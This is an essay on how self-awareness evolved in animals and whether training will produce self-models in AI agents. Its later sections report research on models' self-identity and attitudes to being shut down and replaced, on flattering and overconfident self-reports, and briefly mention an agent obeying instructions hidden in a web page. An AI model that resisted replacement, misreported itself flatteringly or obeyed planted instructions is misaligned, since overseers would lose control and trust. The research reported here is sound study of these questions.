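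De Waal proposes instead that self-awareness develops gradually, like an onion growing layer by layer. He thinks no animal lacks it entirely, since even a monkey has to know whether a branch will hold its weight. The capuchins' reactions to mirrors fit this account. Kohda and colleagues object that nobody has an ecological explanation for why only a few species reach the top level.

A third account is that self-awareness evolved independently in great apes, elephants, dolphins and corvids, which all have large brains. Prior and colleagues interpreted their magpie results this way. This account is compatible with de Waal's, because several lineages could have reached the same levels separately. Kohda and colleagues grant that independent origins fit the data in principle, but object again that an explanation is missing. A complex social life cannot be the only cause, because orangutans pass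 the mirror test and are fairly solitary. If the wrasse results are sound, a large brain cannot be the only cause either.

Kohda and colleagues therefore suggest that self-awareness was already present in a fish that lived before the lineage leading to birds and mammals split from that of most living fish. Sogawa and colleagues date this to at least 450 million years ago. Self-awareness would then require only a fairly simple brain, and abilities such as planning and understanding other minds would have built on it later. This would explain why a small fish passes a test that most mammals fail, but only if most of those failures are false negatives. The evidence for fish also comes from one species and one laboratory. In 2018 Kohda and two colleagues reported that another fish, a social cichlid, had failed the mark test.

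These accounts are partly about different abilities. Gallup is writing about a concept of oneself, de Waal includes knowing one's own weight, and Kohda's group is writing about a mental image of one's own face. Great apes could be the only animals with a self-concept in Gallup's sense even if early fish could already recognise themselves. None of the four accounts describes how a unified self-model evolved, and nobody has yet demonstrated one in enough species to trace its history.

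### Counting gains and losses on a small tree

Biologists often compare such histories by counting how many times a trait must have appeared or disappeared, and prefer the one with the fewest changes. The example below only illustrates this method and should not be read as an estimate. It uses eight species and counts every reported pass as valid, including the disputed ones.

```
Early bony fish
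├─ ray-finned fish
│  ├─ cleaner wrasse         pass
│  └─ social cichlid         fail
└─ line leading to birds and mammals
   ├─ birds
   │  ├─ Eurasian magpie     pass
   │  └─ Goffin's cockatoo   fail
   └─ mammals
      ├─ primates
      │  ├─ chimpanzee       pass
      │  └─ rhesus macaque   fail
      └─ branch with whales and carnivores
         ├─ dolphin          pass
         └─ dog              fail
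```

If every failure means the ability is absent, separate origins require fewer evolutionary changes than a single origin. Separate origins in the wrasse, magpie, chimpanzee and dolphin lineages require four gains and no losses. A single origin in early bony fish requires five changes, because after the one gain, the cichlid, cockatoo, macaque and dog lineages must each have lost the ability.

If we don't count failures as evidence, the four remaining species all have the ability. A single early gain then explains all four, while separate origins would still require four gains. The third row of the table shows the result if only the chimpanzee's pass is genuine and the other seven species lack the ability.

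| How to read the results | Changes with recent origins | Changes with one early origin |
|---|---|---|
| All passes count, failures mean absence | 4 gains | 1 gain + 4 losses |
| All passes count, failures are unknown | 4 gains | 1 gain |
| Only the chimpanzee passes, the rest lack the ability | 1 gain | 1 gain + 4 losses |

In the third row, an early origin needs only four losses because one loss in a common ancestor can account for both fish, another for both birds, and another for the dolphin and the dog. The fourth loss is in the macaque lineage.

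The same tree can therefore support any of the three histories in which a species either has self-awareness or lacks it. De Waal's gradual levels don't fit this method, because the count would need a measured level for each species rather than a pass or a fail.

The first result is also fragile, because data for one species can change it to a tie. If the dog is scored as unknown instead of as a fail, because dogs rely on smell, both histories need four changes. If the Asian elephant is added as a pass, based on one elephant's success in one session, both need five.

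The count is also based on the assumption that gaining an ability is as likely as losing it. If each gain counts as much as *g* losses, the total is 4*g* for four separate origins and *g* + 4 for one early origin followed by four losses. The early origin has the lower total whenever *g* is greater than 4/3. Complex abilities are probably easier to lose than to gain, so an early origin might be the better explanation even if every failure is genuine.

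But treating every failure as unknown guarantees the conclusion that there was an early origin. If biologists recorded only the animals that can fly and marked all others as unknown, the same method would lead them to conclude that bats, birds and insects inherited flight from one flying ancestor. Kohda and colleagues are right that many failures are weak evidence, but unless some failures count as evidence that a species lacks the ability, no result could contradict the early origin they propose.

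A better count would give more weight to a failure if the animals had become used to the mirror, cared about the mark and could reach it. The carrion crows' failures nearly meet this standard, while those of dogs should count for much less. Kohda and colleagues recommend retesting most species with marks that matter to them, and also studying sharks and rays, which branched off before the bony fish. If many species then passed, an early origin would become much more likely. If most still failed, the wrasse would seem either to have evolved the ability separately or to be unusually good at finding parasites.

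## Why a unified self-model might evolve

A family tree can suggest when an ability appeared, but not how it helped the animals that had it. Researchers have proposed four main pressures that might favour self-models. Most of these proposals are explanations of something narrower than a unified self-model, such as mirror recognition, so a pressure could be real and still not produce a unified self-model.

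| Explanation | What the animal has to do | Where self-models should be richest |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Separate the sensations it causes from those it doesn't | Animals that move in many different ways |
| Climbing | Allow for its own weight on branches that bend | Large animals that live in trees |
| Social life | Know how it compares with others and what they may do | Animals with complicated societies |
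| Single body | Keep one body alive and choose one course at a time | Animals whose parts live and die together |

### Movement and its side effects

Almost any movement changes what an animal senses, so Jékely and colleagues argue that animals were dealing with the effects of their own actions before they had nervous systems. A sponge, for example, pumps water through its body and filters food from it, and cells near the outlet probably sense the current. When waste clogs the canals and the current drops, the sponge contracts and expels the waste.

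Biologists have so far found corollary discharge only in animals with two-sided bodies, not in jellyfish. Jékely and colleagues suggest that this may depend on how varied an animal's movements are. An animal that always swims the same way can use a fixed correction for the effects of swimming on its senses, but one that makes many different movements needs a signal for the movement it is making now. It is also possible that jellyfish have such signals and nobody has found them yet.

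If this explanation is right, animals with a wider range of movement should be better integrated. Jellyfish and their relatives fit the prediction. *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal that usually stays attached to one spot, has several separate nerve networks, each running through the whole body and producing particular behaviours. Swimming jellyfish are more coordinated and have gravity sensors spaced around the edge of the bell. Comb jellies, a different group of swimmers, seem to have evolved their gravity sensors independently.

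If the need to distinguish self-caused sensations from external ones were enough to produce a unified self-model, nearly every moving animal should have one. A cricket uses an internal signal to quiet its own hearing while it chirps, and it doesn't need to share that signal with any other system. The best argument for sharing such signals is that one movement often affects several senses. A turn changes what an animal sees, the forces on its balance organs and the flow of air over its body, so it may be efficient to send one signal about the turn to all the systems involved. This sharing would connect action with the body, but not with memory or knowledge.

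Merker's *The liabilities of mobility* (2005) raises another difficulty. People experience a stable world even though their eyes sit in a swivelling head on a jointed body, and they are unaware of the corrections that keep it stable. The brain apparently uses information about the body's movements early in processing, without making it generally available. An animal that corrects well for its own movements could therefore have less information about itself to share across its brain.

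### Heavy apes on thin branches

In *Arboreal Clambering and the Evolution of Self-Conception*, Povinelli and Cant (1995) tried to explain why mirror recognition among primates seemed to be limited to great apes and humans. They proposed that an ancestor of this group, living in the Miocene (about 23 to 5 million years ago), was so heavy that treetop branches might not hold it. According to Wright's *The Tarzan Syndrome*, they pictured an ape at least three times as heavy as the largest tree-dwelling monkey.

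When a branch bends only slightly, its tip sinks in proportion to the weight on it, so an 80-kilogram orangutan bends a branch about ten times as far as an 8-kilogram monkey would. But stiffness rises with the fourth power of thickness, so a branch of the same length only has to be about 1.8 times as thick (the fourth root of 10) to bend as little under the orangutan as the thinner branch does under the monkey.

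An ape that keeps to thick branches could manage without representing its own weight. But it has to use thin ones when it crosses from one tree to the next, because the gaps are narrowest between the thin outer branches. *The Ontogeny of Gap Crossing Behaviour in Bornean Orangutans (Pongo pygmaeus wurmbii)* describes how orangutans cross these gaps by pulling in thin branches from the next tree or by using their own mass to bend a support. An orangutan may hold a vine with one hand and a branch with the other, brace a foot against the trunk, and rock until the tree sways close enough to its neighbour.

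Povinelli and Cant argue that the routine running and leaping of monkeys would not work for an animal this heavy. Povinelli drew on Piaget, who thought that children become aware of themselves as causes when their actions don't work. An ape that falls 10 metres when a branch breaks would benefit from learning that its own weight broke the branch. Over many generations, selection would favour apes that could represent themselves as causes.

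Some evidence fits the hypothesis. Orangutans spend more time in trees than any other great ape, and they pass the mirror test despite being fairly solitary. Gibbons and siamangs, small apes that also live in trees, fail it, according to the University of Queensland (2009).

Gorillas are harder to explain because they are the heaviest apes, yet most fail the mirror test. Murray, Anderson and Gallup (2022), in *Mirror self-recognition in gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)*, scored 21 gorilla studies and found that methods had improved but results had not, so poor methods alone cannot explain the failures. They describe two other explanations. Povinelli suggested that development changed as gorillas took to living on the ground, which "turned off" the ability. Gallup suggested that gorillas lost it through genetic drift, which is random change in how common gene variants are.

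Gorillas still climb and have to deal with branches that bend, which makes both replies less convincing. For *The locomotor ecology of wild western lowland gorillas*, King, Chappell and colleagues (2025) followed a group in Gabon for a year and found that its members moved about the canopy quite freely. They often walked upright on several small branches at once, steadying themselves with their hands. The silverback, at an estimated 170 kilograms, spent less time above 20 metres than the others but used similar numbers of branches.

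One could still defend the hypothesis by arguing that travelling from tree to tree is what matters. An earlier field study, cited by King and colleagues, found that gorillas rarely did this for long and usually walked on the ground between feeding sites. One could also argue that gorillas kept their knowledge of their weight and lost only the ability to apply it to a mirror. This explanation fits their success with the food box, but it weakens the link between climbing and mirror recognition, which was the main evidence for the hypothesis.

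De Waal objected that some spider monkeys climb in ways as complex and planned as orangutans do. Povinelli replied that when a branch bends under a monkey, the monkey just holds on, whereas an orangutan plans how to bend it. In *There is no Other Monkey in the Mirror for Spider Monkeys*, Murray, Schaffner and colleagues gave seven spider monkeys a mirror for three five-minute sessions. The monkeys neither threatened nor greeted their reflections, which is unusual, but they didn't use the mirror to examine themselves either. Chimpanzees can take days to start doing this, so 15 minutes is too short to settle the argument.

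Small animals and swimmers are a bigger problem for the climbing hypothesis. Water supports a dolphin's weight and a cleaner wrasse weighs very little, so neither faces a heavy climber's risk of breaking branches. One could reasonably limit the hypothesis to apes and suppose that other lineages had other reasons to evolve self-recognition, but then climbing cannot explain why distantly related animals would converge on self-models.

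### Life among others

According to the social hypothesis, animals benefit from knowing themselves because they have to compete and cooperate with others. An animal in a group needs to know how its strength and rank compare with a rival's. Vanhooland and colleagues credit versions of this hypothesis to several researchers, including the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. In Gallup's version, self-knowledge also helps an animal understand other minds.

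The cleaner wrasse illustrates the simpler kind of comparison. Kohda and colleagues explain that these fish live in groups of one male and several females, ranked by size. All of them begin their reproductive lives as females, and only the largest become male. A wrasse therefore has a strong reason to track its size relative to others. Kohda and colleagues also speculate that dealing with the many fish it cleans helps a wrasse to perceive its own agency.

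Social decisions could plausibly have led to a unified self-model because they draw on several kinds of information about the animal itself at once. Whether an animal should fight depends on its size, its injuries, how earlier fights went and how sure it is of winning. Climbing, by contrast, mainly requires information about the body and its movements.

If the hypothesis is right, animals in complicated societies should have the richest self-models. But macaques live in such societies and fail the mirror test, while orangutans, which are mostly solitary, pass it. Kohda and colleagues reply that solitary animals also have neighbours, mates, predators and prey to deal with. This answers the objection but makes the hypothesis less informative, because almost every animal then has a social life of the relevant kind. A better reply is that the mirror test misses much of what macaques know about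 themselves, as the cursor and memory experiments suggest.

In the 1990s Povinelli had evidence against Gallup's proposed link between knowing oneself and understanding others. Wright reports that Povinelli's chimpanzees begged for food from a person with a bucket over her head as often as from one with a bucket on her shoulder. Povinelli concluded that chimpanzees might have a concept of themselves without understanding that others see or want things. That conclusion is less secure since the later experiment in which apes used their own experience of a barrier to predict where a man would search.

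Octopuses are mostly solitary but seem to have a partly unified model of the body, so such a model can evolve without a complex society. Complex societies might still help explain why some animals connect their body model with memories and judgements of what they know.

### One body that has to stay alive

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed that a basic kind of self, the *proto-self*, consists of brain systems that represent the state of the body and keep it within the range needed for survival. In *We Are Beast Machines* (Nautilus, 2021), Anil Seth similarly argues that the most basic reason to have a brain is to predict and regulate *essential variables*, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby's term for quantities such as temperature, blood sugar and oxygen that must stay within narrow limits. He thinks experiences of selfhood grow out of this regulation.

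Merker's theory, with its single decision-making centre, adds the need to choose. Combining these ideas gives an argument for common control:

1. **Shared survival.** If the heart stops or a predator bites through the neck, every part of the animal dies.
2. **Shared energy.** Muscles, gut and brain draw on the same reserves, so energy spent on running is no longer available for healing.
3. **One location.** The animal can't be at the river and in its burrow at the same time.
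4. **Competing needs.** Thirst may favour going to the river while fear favours staying in the burrow.
5. **Common control.** Some process has to settle which need prevails, or the animal will dither or pull in two directions.

This is a good argument for unified control, but it doesn't show that an animal needs a unified self-model. Suppose that an animal's thirst has a strength of 0.7 and its hunger 0.6, and that each drive suppresses the other. Because thirst is stronger, the animal walks to the river. Each drive responds to one fact about the body, and nothing in the animal has to combine these facts into a representation of its overall condition.

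Now suppose the animal has injured a leg and can walk only 2 kilometres, but the river is 3 kilometres away. If the injury affects only how the animal walks, it sets off and collapses on the way. It would do better if information about the leg also affected where it chose to go.

Evolution could solve this by adding a separate connection from the injured leg to the choice of destination, but the number of such connections grows quickly. If five facts about the body matter to eight skills, connecting each fact directly to each skill takes 5 × 8 = 40 links. A shared store that receives all five facts and serves all eight skills takes 5 + 8 = 13. With only two facts and two skills, both arrangements take four. This count is crude, since real nervous systems may need only some of the links and a shared store has drawbacks. Still, it suggests that a unified self-model is worth having when an animal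 has many skills and a body whose condition often changes.

### Jellyfish, sea stars and insect colonies

Having one vulnerable body does not always lead an animal to evolve a central controller. Jellyfish and sea stars can starve or be eaten like other animals, but neither has much central control. A sea star has a ring of nerve tissue around its mouth and a nerve cord in each arm, but no brain.

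One reply is that an animal can coordinate its body without a central controller. A sea star usually crawls in one direction even though its arms have hundreds of separate feet. Jékely and colleagues suggest that even unconnected nerve networks in *Hydra* can affect one another because they move the same soft body.

The conditions in this argument, shared survival and conflicting needs, come in degrees. A jellyfish that drifts and eats what touches its tentacles has few conflicts to settle. Many sea stars can lose an arm and regrow it, so their parts share a fate less completely than a bird's do. Common control should therefore be strongest where survival is most closely shared and needs conflict most often. The octopus fits this pattern only partly, because it has many competing needs as it hunts, hides and solves problems, yet much of its control is local.

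Insect colonies provide a contrasting test of the argument because each colony has many bodies. When a honeybee swarm needs a new home, scouts inspect different sites and dance to recruit other bees, dancing more for better sites. Once enough scouts have gathered at one site, the whole swarm flies there. No bee has to compare all the options or represent the condition of the swarm.

A colony also shares its food stores and depends on its queen, so it meets most of the conditions without having a single body. This suggests that shared fate matters more than physical connection. The colony also shows that many separate agents can reach one decision without a unified representation of themselves. Defenders of the single-body explanation can reply that foragers go to many places at once and that a colony can survive losing hundreds of them. It has to act as a unit only for decisions it cannot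 split, such as where to live.

### Where general intelligence comes in

Neither the movement explanation nor the single-body explanation depends on general intelligence. A fruit fly, like a chimpanzee, has to tell its own turns from movements in the world and choose between competing needs. Seth says that consciousness has more to do with being alive than with being intelligent. If these explanations are right, partly unified self-models should be common even in animals with simple behaviour. The fly's steering system is a promising example.

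In the climbing hypothesis, greater intelligence is partly a by-product of solving the problem of moving a heavy body. Povinelli and Cant thought that once apes could represent themselves as causes, they could elaborate that understanding "almost indefinitely". The social hypothesis allows several orders of events. Living in groups might favour intelligence and self-knowledge separately, so that they occur together without either causing the other. In Gallup's version, self-awareness comes first and makes more sophisticated social intelligence possible.

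Only one suggestion here treats something like general intelligence as a cause. Kohda and colleagues consider whether a complex brain might be enough to produce self-awareness without a complex social life. That would explain self-awareness in orangutans, but not in the small-brained wrasses they studied.

The number of links between facts and skills suggests a more limited role for intelligence. Having one vulnerable body would create the need for common control, and having many flexible skills would make it worthwhile for those skills to share information about the self. Biologists could test this by attaching a small weight to related birds with similar bodies but different ranges of skills. The more versatile species should adjust more readily in tasks it has not practised with the weight. This result would not show that versatility has the same effect in a system without a body to keep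 alive, such as an AI, because all the birds tested would have one.

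## What the animal evidence implies for AI systems

The argument from animals to AI runs as follows:

1. **Animals.** Intelligent animals in several lineages evolved self-models.
2. **Usefulness.** They did so because self-models helped them to act.
3. **Similar tasks.** AI systems face tasks that make similar demands.
4. **Training.** Training favours whatever improves a system's performance, much as natural selection favours whatever helps animals survive and breed.
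5. **Conclusion.** Training will therefore tend to produce self-models in capable AI systems.

*Capability pressure* is a convenient name for the tendency that this argument supposes, that demanding tasks favour systems that model themselves.

The first premise is true if a self-model can be small and serve one purpose. If the self-model must be unified, the premise goes beyond the evidence, because nobody has shown that any animal's body knowledge, memory and confidence draw on shared information. Fruit flies and cleaner wrasses also have self-related abilities, so these abilities may have little to do with high intelligence.

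The second premise is plausible for some abilities. For example, an ant that could not register its own turns would miss its nest. But it is less clear how recognising its reflection would help a wild animal.

The third premise holds in part. An AI agent is typically a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser. Its working record mixes its own earlier messages with its user's requests and text from the web. An agent that confuses these sources might obey an instruction a stranger hid in a web page. Efference copies solve a similar problem for animals. However, language models don't share a climbing animal's problem of judging whether a branch will hold its weight.

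*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to generalise to goals with several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the proof to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. Both results are about models of the environment. A chess program can predict the board without any information about itself, but a robot whose motors overheat needs such information to plan well. The theorems therefore give reason to expect self-models only in tasks where the agent's own condition affects what happens next.

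### Animals cannot separate capability from having a body

Even if all the animal evidence were sound, it would leave a confound, which the table shows.

| | One vulnerable body | No single vulnerable body |
|---|---|---|
| **High capability** | Chimpanzees, dolphins, crows, octopuses | Current AI agents |
| **Low capability** | Jellyfish, sea stars | Spam filters, pocket calculators |

Every animal has a body, so comparing crows with jellyfish could show that capability makes a difference in creatures with bodies, but not that it would do the same without one. Similarly, testing a drug only on patients who already take a second drug can't show whether the first works alone. If animals evolved common control because they had one body to keep alive, capable systems without bodies may never face the same pressure.

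Current AI agents offer a case missing from the animal evidence, because they are increasingly capable and one model can run as many copies. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that public models are rapidly improving at skills relevant to AI research and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. Stopping one copy of a model leaves the others working, and two copies can try two solutions at once. A single run still has some of an animal's constraints, since it has limited room for its records and usually has to settle on one next step.

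It is not even obvious what counts as the self of such a system. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five models on statements about what "I" refers to. Some versions learned to identify themselves as their weights, the numbers that training sets. Others learned to identify themselves as one running process, a family of models, a goal or a set of preferences. Each version trained on 1,200 short dialogues that expressed no wishes or intentions.

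The researchers then told each version about an identical copy running elsewhere and asked whether that copy was itself. Before the training, the models agreed less than 1 percent of the time. Afterwards, versions that identified with their weights agreed 70 percent of the time, and those that identified with their preferences agreed 83 percent of the time. Those that identified with a single process never agreed. The versions that identified with their weights approved of being shut down and replaced 74 percent of the time if the replacement was identical, but 18 percent if it was unrelated.

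The models gave multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations, so the results don't show what they would do if someone tried to replace them. Still, an animal cannot learn from 1,200 sentences that it will survive its own death in another body. An animal's body largely determines what it has to protect, whereas training can change what a language model protects.

Language models are not a clean test of intelligence without a body, because they learn from text by people who have bodies and constantly describe themselves. A model can therefore talk fluently about itself without having any information about its own states. The best experiments change something inside the model and look for an effect on what it says about itself.

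### A mark on the model's own messages

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models the same text under three labels: the model's own earlier message, the user's message and the system's message (the background instructions for the conversation). Because the wording was identical, any difference in how a model processed the text had to come from the label.

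In 13 models, internal activity distinguished the model's "own" message from the other two. Seven of these models could also identify who had written the message, while none of the 12 models without this internal distinction could. If the two abilities were unrelated, the probability of this result would be only 0.004. Qwen3.8-27B put the probability that a message was its own at 77 percent for its own messages and at most 7 percent for others.

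The researchers edited the mark in six of the seven models. When they replaced it with the activity for a user's message, the models almost entirely stopped claiming their own messages. Adding the mark to a user's message made the models more likely to claim that message, though the effect varied widely in size. The edits didn't affect the models' ability to multiply or to report the last number in the text.

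The most interesting test was a guessing game in which one message announced that its writer had chosen a secret number. The model should wait for a guess if it had written that message, and make a guess if the user had. Nobody asked the model who had written it. In the models that could play, editing the same mark shifted their role in the expected direction.

Here, one piece of self-related information guides two different behaviours, and changing it changes both. Nobody has yet run the equivalent test on a crow, which would mean adding a weight and checking several skills. The integration in these models is real, but it involves a single fact and does not extend to every model. Two of the six edited models could say which messages were theirs but failed to use this in the game, even before any edits.

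The mark may also be superficial. The models were recognising an assigned source rather than their own style, because they had not written the "own" messages. When Qwen3.8-27B answered without reasoning first, removing an empty block that normally accompanies its messages cut the share it claimed as its own from 79 to 10 percent. When it reasoned first, it still claimed 63 percent without the block.

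### Noticing a planted concept and naming it

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can report on their own internal activity. For example, he recorded the activity pattern associated with text in capital letters, injected it into a model during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept about 20 percent of the time. They sometimes did so before the concept had affected their visible text, and in those cases they could not have inferred it by reading their own words.

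Lindsey also put a word into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models tended to answer no, but they answered yes more often if he had planted the matching concept in their internal activity beforehand. Planting the concept had the most effect at an earlier stage of processing than in two of his other tests, which suggests that the abilities he tested involve different mechanisms.

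*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the circuits in smaller models and found that noticing that a concept has been planted and naming that concept depend on largely separate mechanisms. Noticing is more informative about self-monitoring, because a model could name a planted "bread" simply by being pushed towards the word.

Together these studies suggest separate abilities that partly overlap. Nobody has tested whether the mark on a model's own messages also plays a part in noticing planted concepts, and the evidence for most animals has the same kind of gap.

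### Does self-knowledge grow with capability?

If capability pressure is strong, more capable models should know more about themselves. Some results fit this prediction. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in Lindsey's study, generally did best. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) gave models a simulated body whose colour they could see only in a mirror, and asked them to walk to a cube of the same colour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in about 90 percent of trials and the much smaller Ministral 3 14B in about 10 percent. Gemma 4 26B looked in the mirror every time but chose correctly in only 57 percent of trials.

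The wrasse result is a reason not to infer too much from a mirror test, and these models' training data presumably included a lot of text about mirrors. Because the models have simulated bodies, they are also a poor test of what happens in a system without a body.

Other results fit badly. Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's level of self-recognition and its score on graduate-level science questions (ρ = 0.07). In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer in each school or university subject if a user objected. The predictions barely correlated with the models' actual behaviour (*r* = 0.04). The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models were shown the exact test questions, but it was 0.28 when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead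 of themselves.

The models' self-descriptions apparently came from a rough theory of how AI systems behave, with a flattering bias. The most advanced models were not detectably better at describing themselves, though a small improvement cannot be ruled out. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reaches the more favourable conclusion that advanced models do have privileged access to how they will behave, though success on one task does not readily carry over to another.

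Judging its chances of success should be particularly useful to an agent. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident. The models made fairly sensible decisions about which tasks to attempt given their estimates of success, but their overconfidence led to costly failures. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling which tasks they could do, although Claude models did improve. Training evidently doesn't always produce much of an ability, even when that ability would be useful.

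*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is broader, testing 18 older models on 15 abilities. Most abilities improved as the overall score rose, but two got worse: keeping track of one's own reasoning and giving a stable account of oneself. The second result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one test has the model name its favourite ice cream ten times, and a system that has never eaten ice cream has little reason to answer consistently.

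### Proposals to give AI a body, or something like one

Some researchers think AI is limited by having no body to regulate. According to McNulty's *Why AI needs a "body" to truly understand the world* (2026), Akila Kadambi and colleagues argued in the journal *Neuron* in April 2026 that AI needs *internal embodiment*. An earlier version of the paper, *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* by Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), defines this as the persistent modelling of an agent's own internal state. It distinguishes this from external embodiment, or interaction with the world, which is the focus of most work on robots and AI agents.

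UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'* explains that persistent signals could track uncertainty, confidence and processing load, and constrain what a system does over time. The proposal does not require artificial hormones or organs. Kadambi and colleagues expect a system with these signals to be safer, because internal penalties would discourage overconfident mistakes. They also propose tests of whether a system can monitor its internal states and remain stable when something disturbs them.

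Part of Kadambi and colleagues' evidence is that several models failed to recognise a walking person in a pattern of moving or still dots, and one described it as a constellation. They attribute human success to a lifetime of bodily experience. But UCLA Health notes that newborns, who have had very little experience of moving about, recognise these displays too. Kadambi and colleagues also report that a newer version of Google's Gemini did much better than an older one, though neither has a body. The proposal to monitor internal states may be good, but this evidence does little to support it.

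Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) focus on vulnerability in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*. They define an embodied agent as one whose sensors, limbs and decision-making are part of the world and can be damaged, and which drifts towards states it can't recover from unless it acts to prevent this. Such an agent has to maintain itself, and they argue that doing so for long in a changing world requires causal models of itself and others.

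Christov-Moore and colleagues connect this to *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions affect what can happen next. In the simplest case, an agent that can reliably bring about *n* different outcomes has an empowerment of log₂ *n* bits. A robot that can bring about eight outcomes has 3 bits. If a broken wheel leaves it with two, it has 1 bit, and if it is wrecked, every action leads to the same outcome and it has 0 bits. To keep its empowerment high, the robot has to predict what would damage it. Because other agents can widen its options, they think it could also learn to protect those agents.

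That last step is the most doubtful, since an agent that protects others because they are useful may stop when they are no longer useful. The argument for self-modelling is stronger, but the paper presents a framework rather than an experiment. Antonio Damasio, who proposed the proto-self, co-wrote both this paper and the one in *Neuron*, so the two papers are not entirely independent.

The opposing view is that a system needs only a suitable boundary. In *Embodiment without Body*, Ma treats a body as the place where a system and its surroundings interact, and this place could be virtual. On this account, an AI system would have functional body ownership if it could tell its own form from the environment, use that form to reach goals and adapt when it changed. Ma cites the rubber-hand illusion and similar effects with virtual bodies. However, people who feel that a rubber hand is theirs already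 have a body, so the illusion shows that ownership can extend to other objects but doesn't show that it can arise without a body.

Task demands might be enough even without a virtual body. Li and colleagues suspect that the mark on a model's own messages forms when developers train the model to act as an agent, because an agent has to keep its own records apart from everything else. Qwen3.8-27B has the mark, while two earlier models with the same architecture do not, so architecture alone cannot explain it. Nobody has yet compared the same model before and after agent training.

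Robots do not fit neatly into either column of the table. *Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics* (Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska, 2024) describes robots that learn the layout of their own bodies or distinguish themselves from others. But there is little research on robots that sense their internal condition, and few robots have artificial skin. A robot can therefore have a body without having to keep it alive, and engineers could in principle vary these two properties separately.

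### How training differs from natural selection

Natural selection acts on whole animals, so a trait that helps at any point in an animal's life can spread. Training adjusts a network to do better on tasks its developers choose, so it does not directly favor a self-related ability that would be useful later but does not improve performance on those tasks. Blandfort and Pawar point out that neither learning to predict text nor learning which answers people prefer rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies.

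Training can produce a self-related ability that no task required. In the *Mechanisms* study, Gemma 3 27B could not detect planted concepts before its training as an assistant, and reported them about equally often whether or not they were there. The researchers had a copy of another model from each stage of its training, and in that model the ability first appeared when it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Nobody was trying to teach it to monitor itself. A self-related ability is therefore weak evidence of capability pressure.

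Evolution also has to build on old parts. *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness* (2025) argues that animals came to use the same circuits for reacting and imagining, so they needed a way to tag what they imagined to keep from running when they pictured a predator. It concludes that engineers can avoid this problem by designing a system differently. That works better for hand-built systems than for language models, because developers choose a language model's architecture and training tasks, but its circuits form during training.

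### Separate abilities or one self-model

The animal evidence reasonably supports a limited form of capability pressure. Very different animals distinguish the effects of their own actions from other events, and several keep track of what they have done or decline tests they would probably fail. All of these abilities are useful to an AI agent on a long task, so developers should expect some of them to appear, unevenly, as they train agents on such tasks.

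The animal evidence gives much less support to the idea of pressure towards one unified self-model. The best reason to expect one is that many skills depend on the changing condition of the same body, but similar reasoning might apply to software. An AI agent might work for a week with a shrinking budget, changing permissions and several unfinished jobs. If each of these facts affects many of its decisions, keeping them in one shared store could help the agent as much as a shared store of facts about its body could help an injured animal.

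Sharing information between parts may also be easy in a language model, because its layers read from and add to a common stream of activity. But information available to every part of a system may still go unused. Six of the 13 models that marked their own messages could not identify which messages were theirs.
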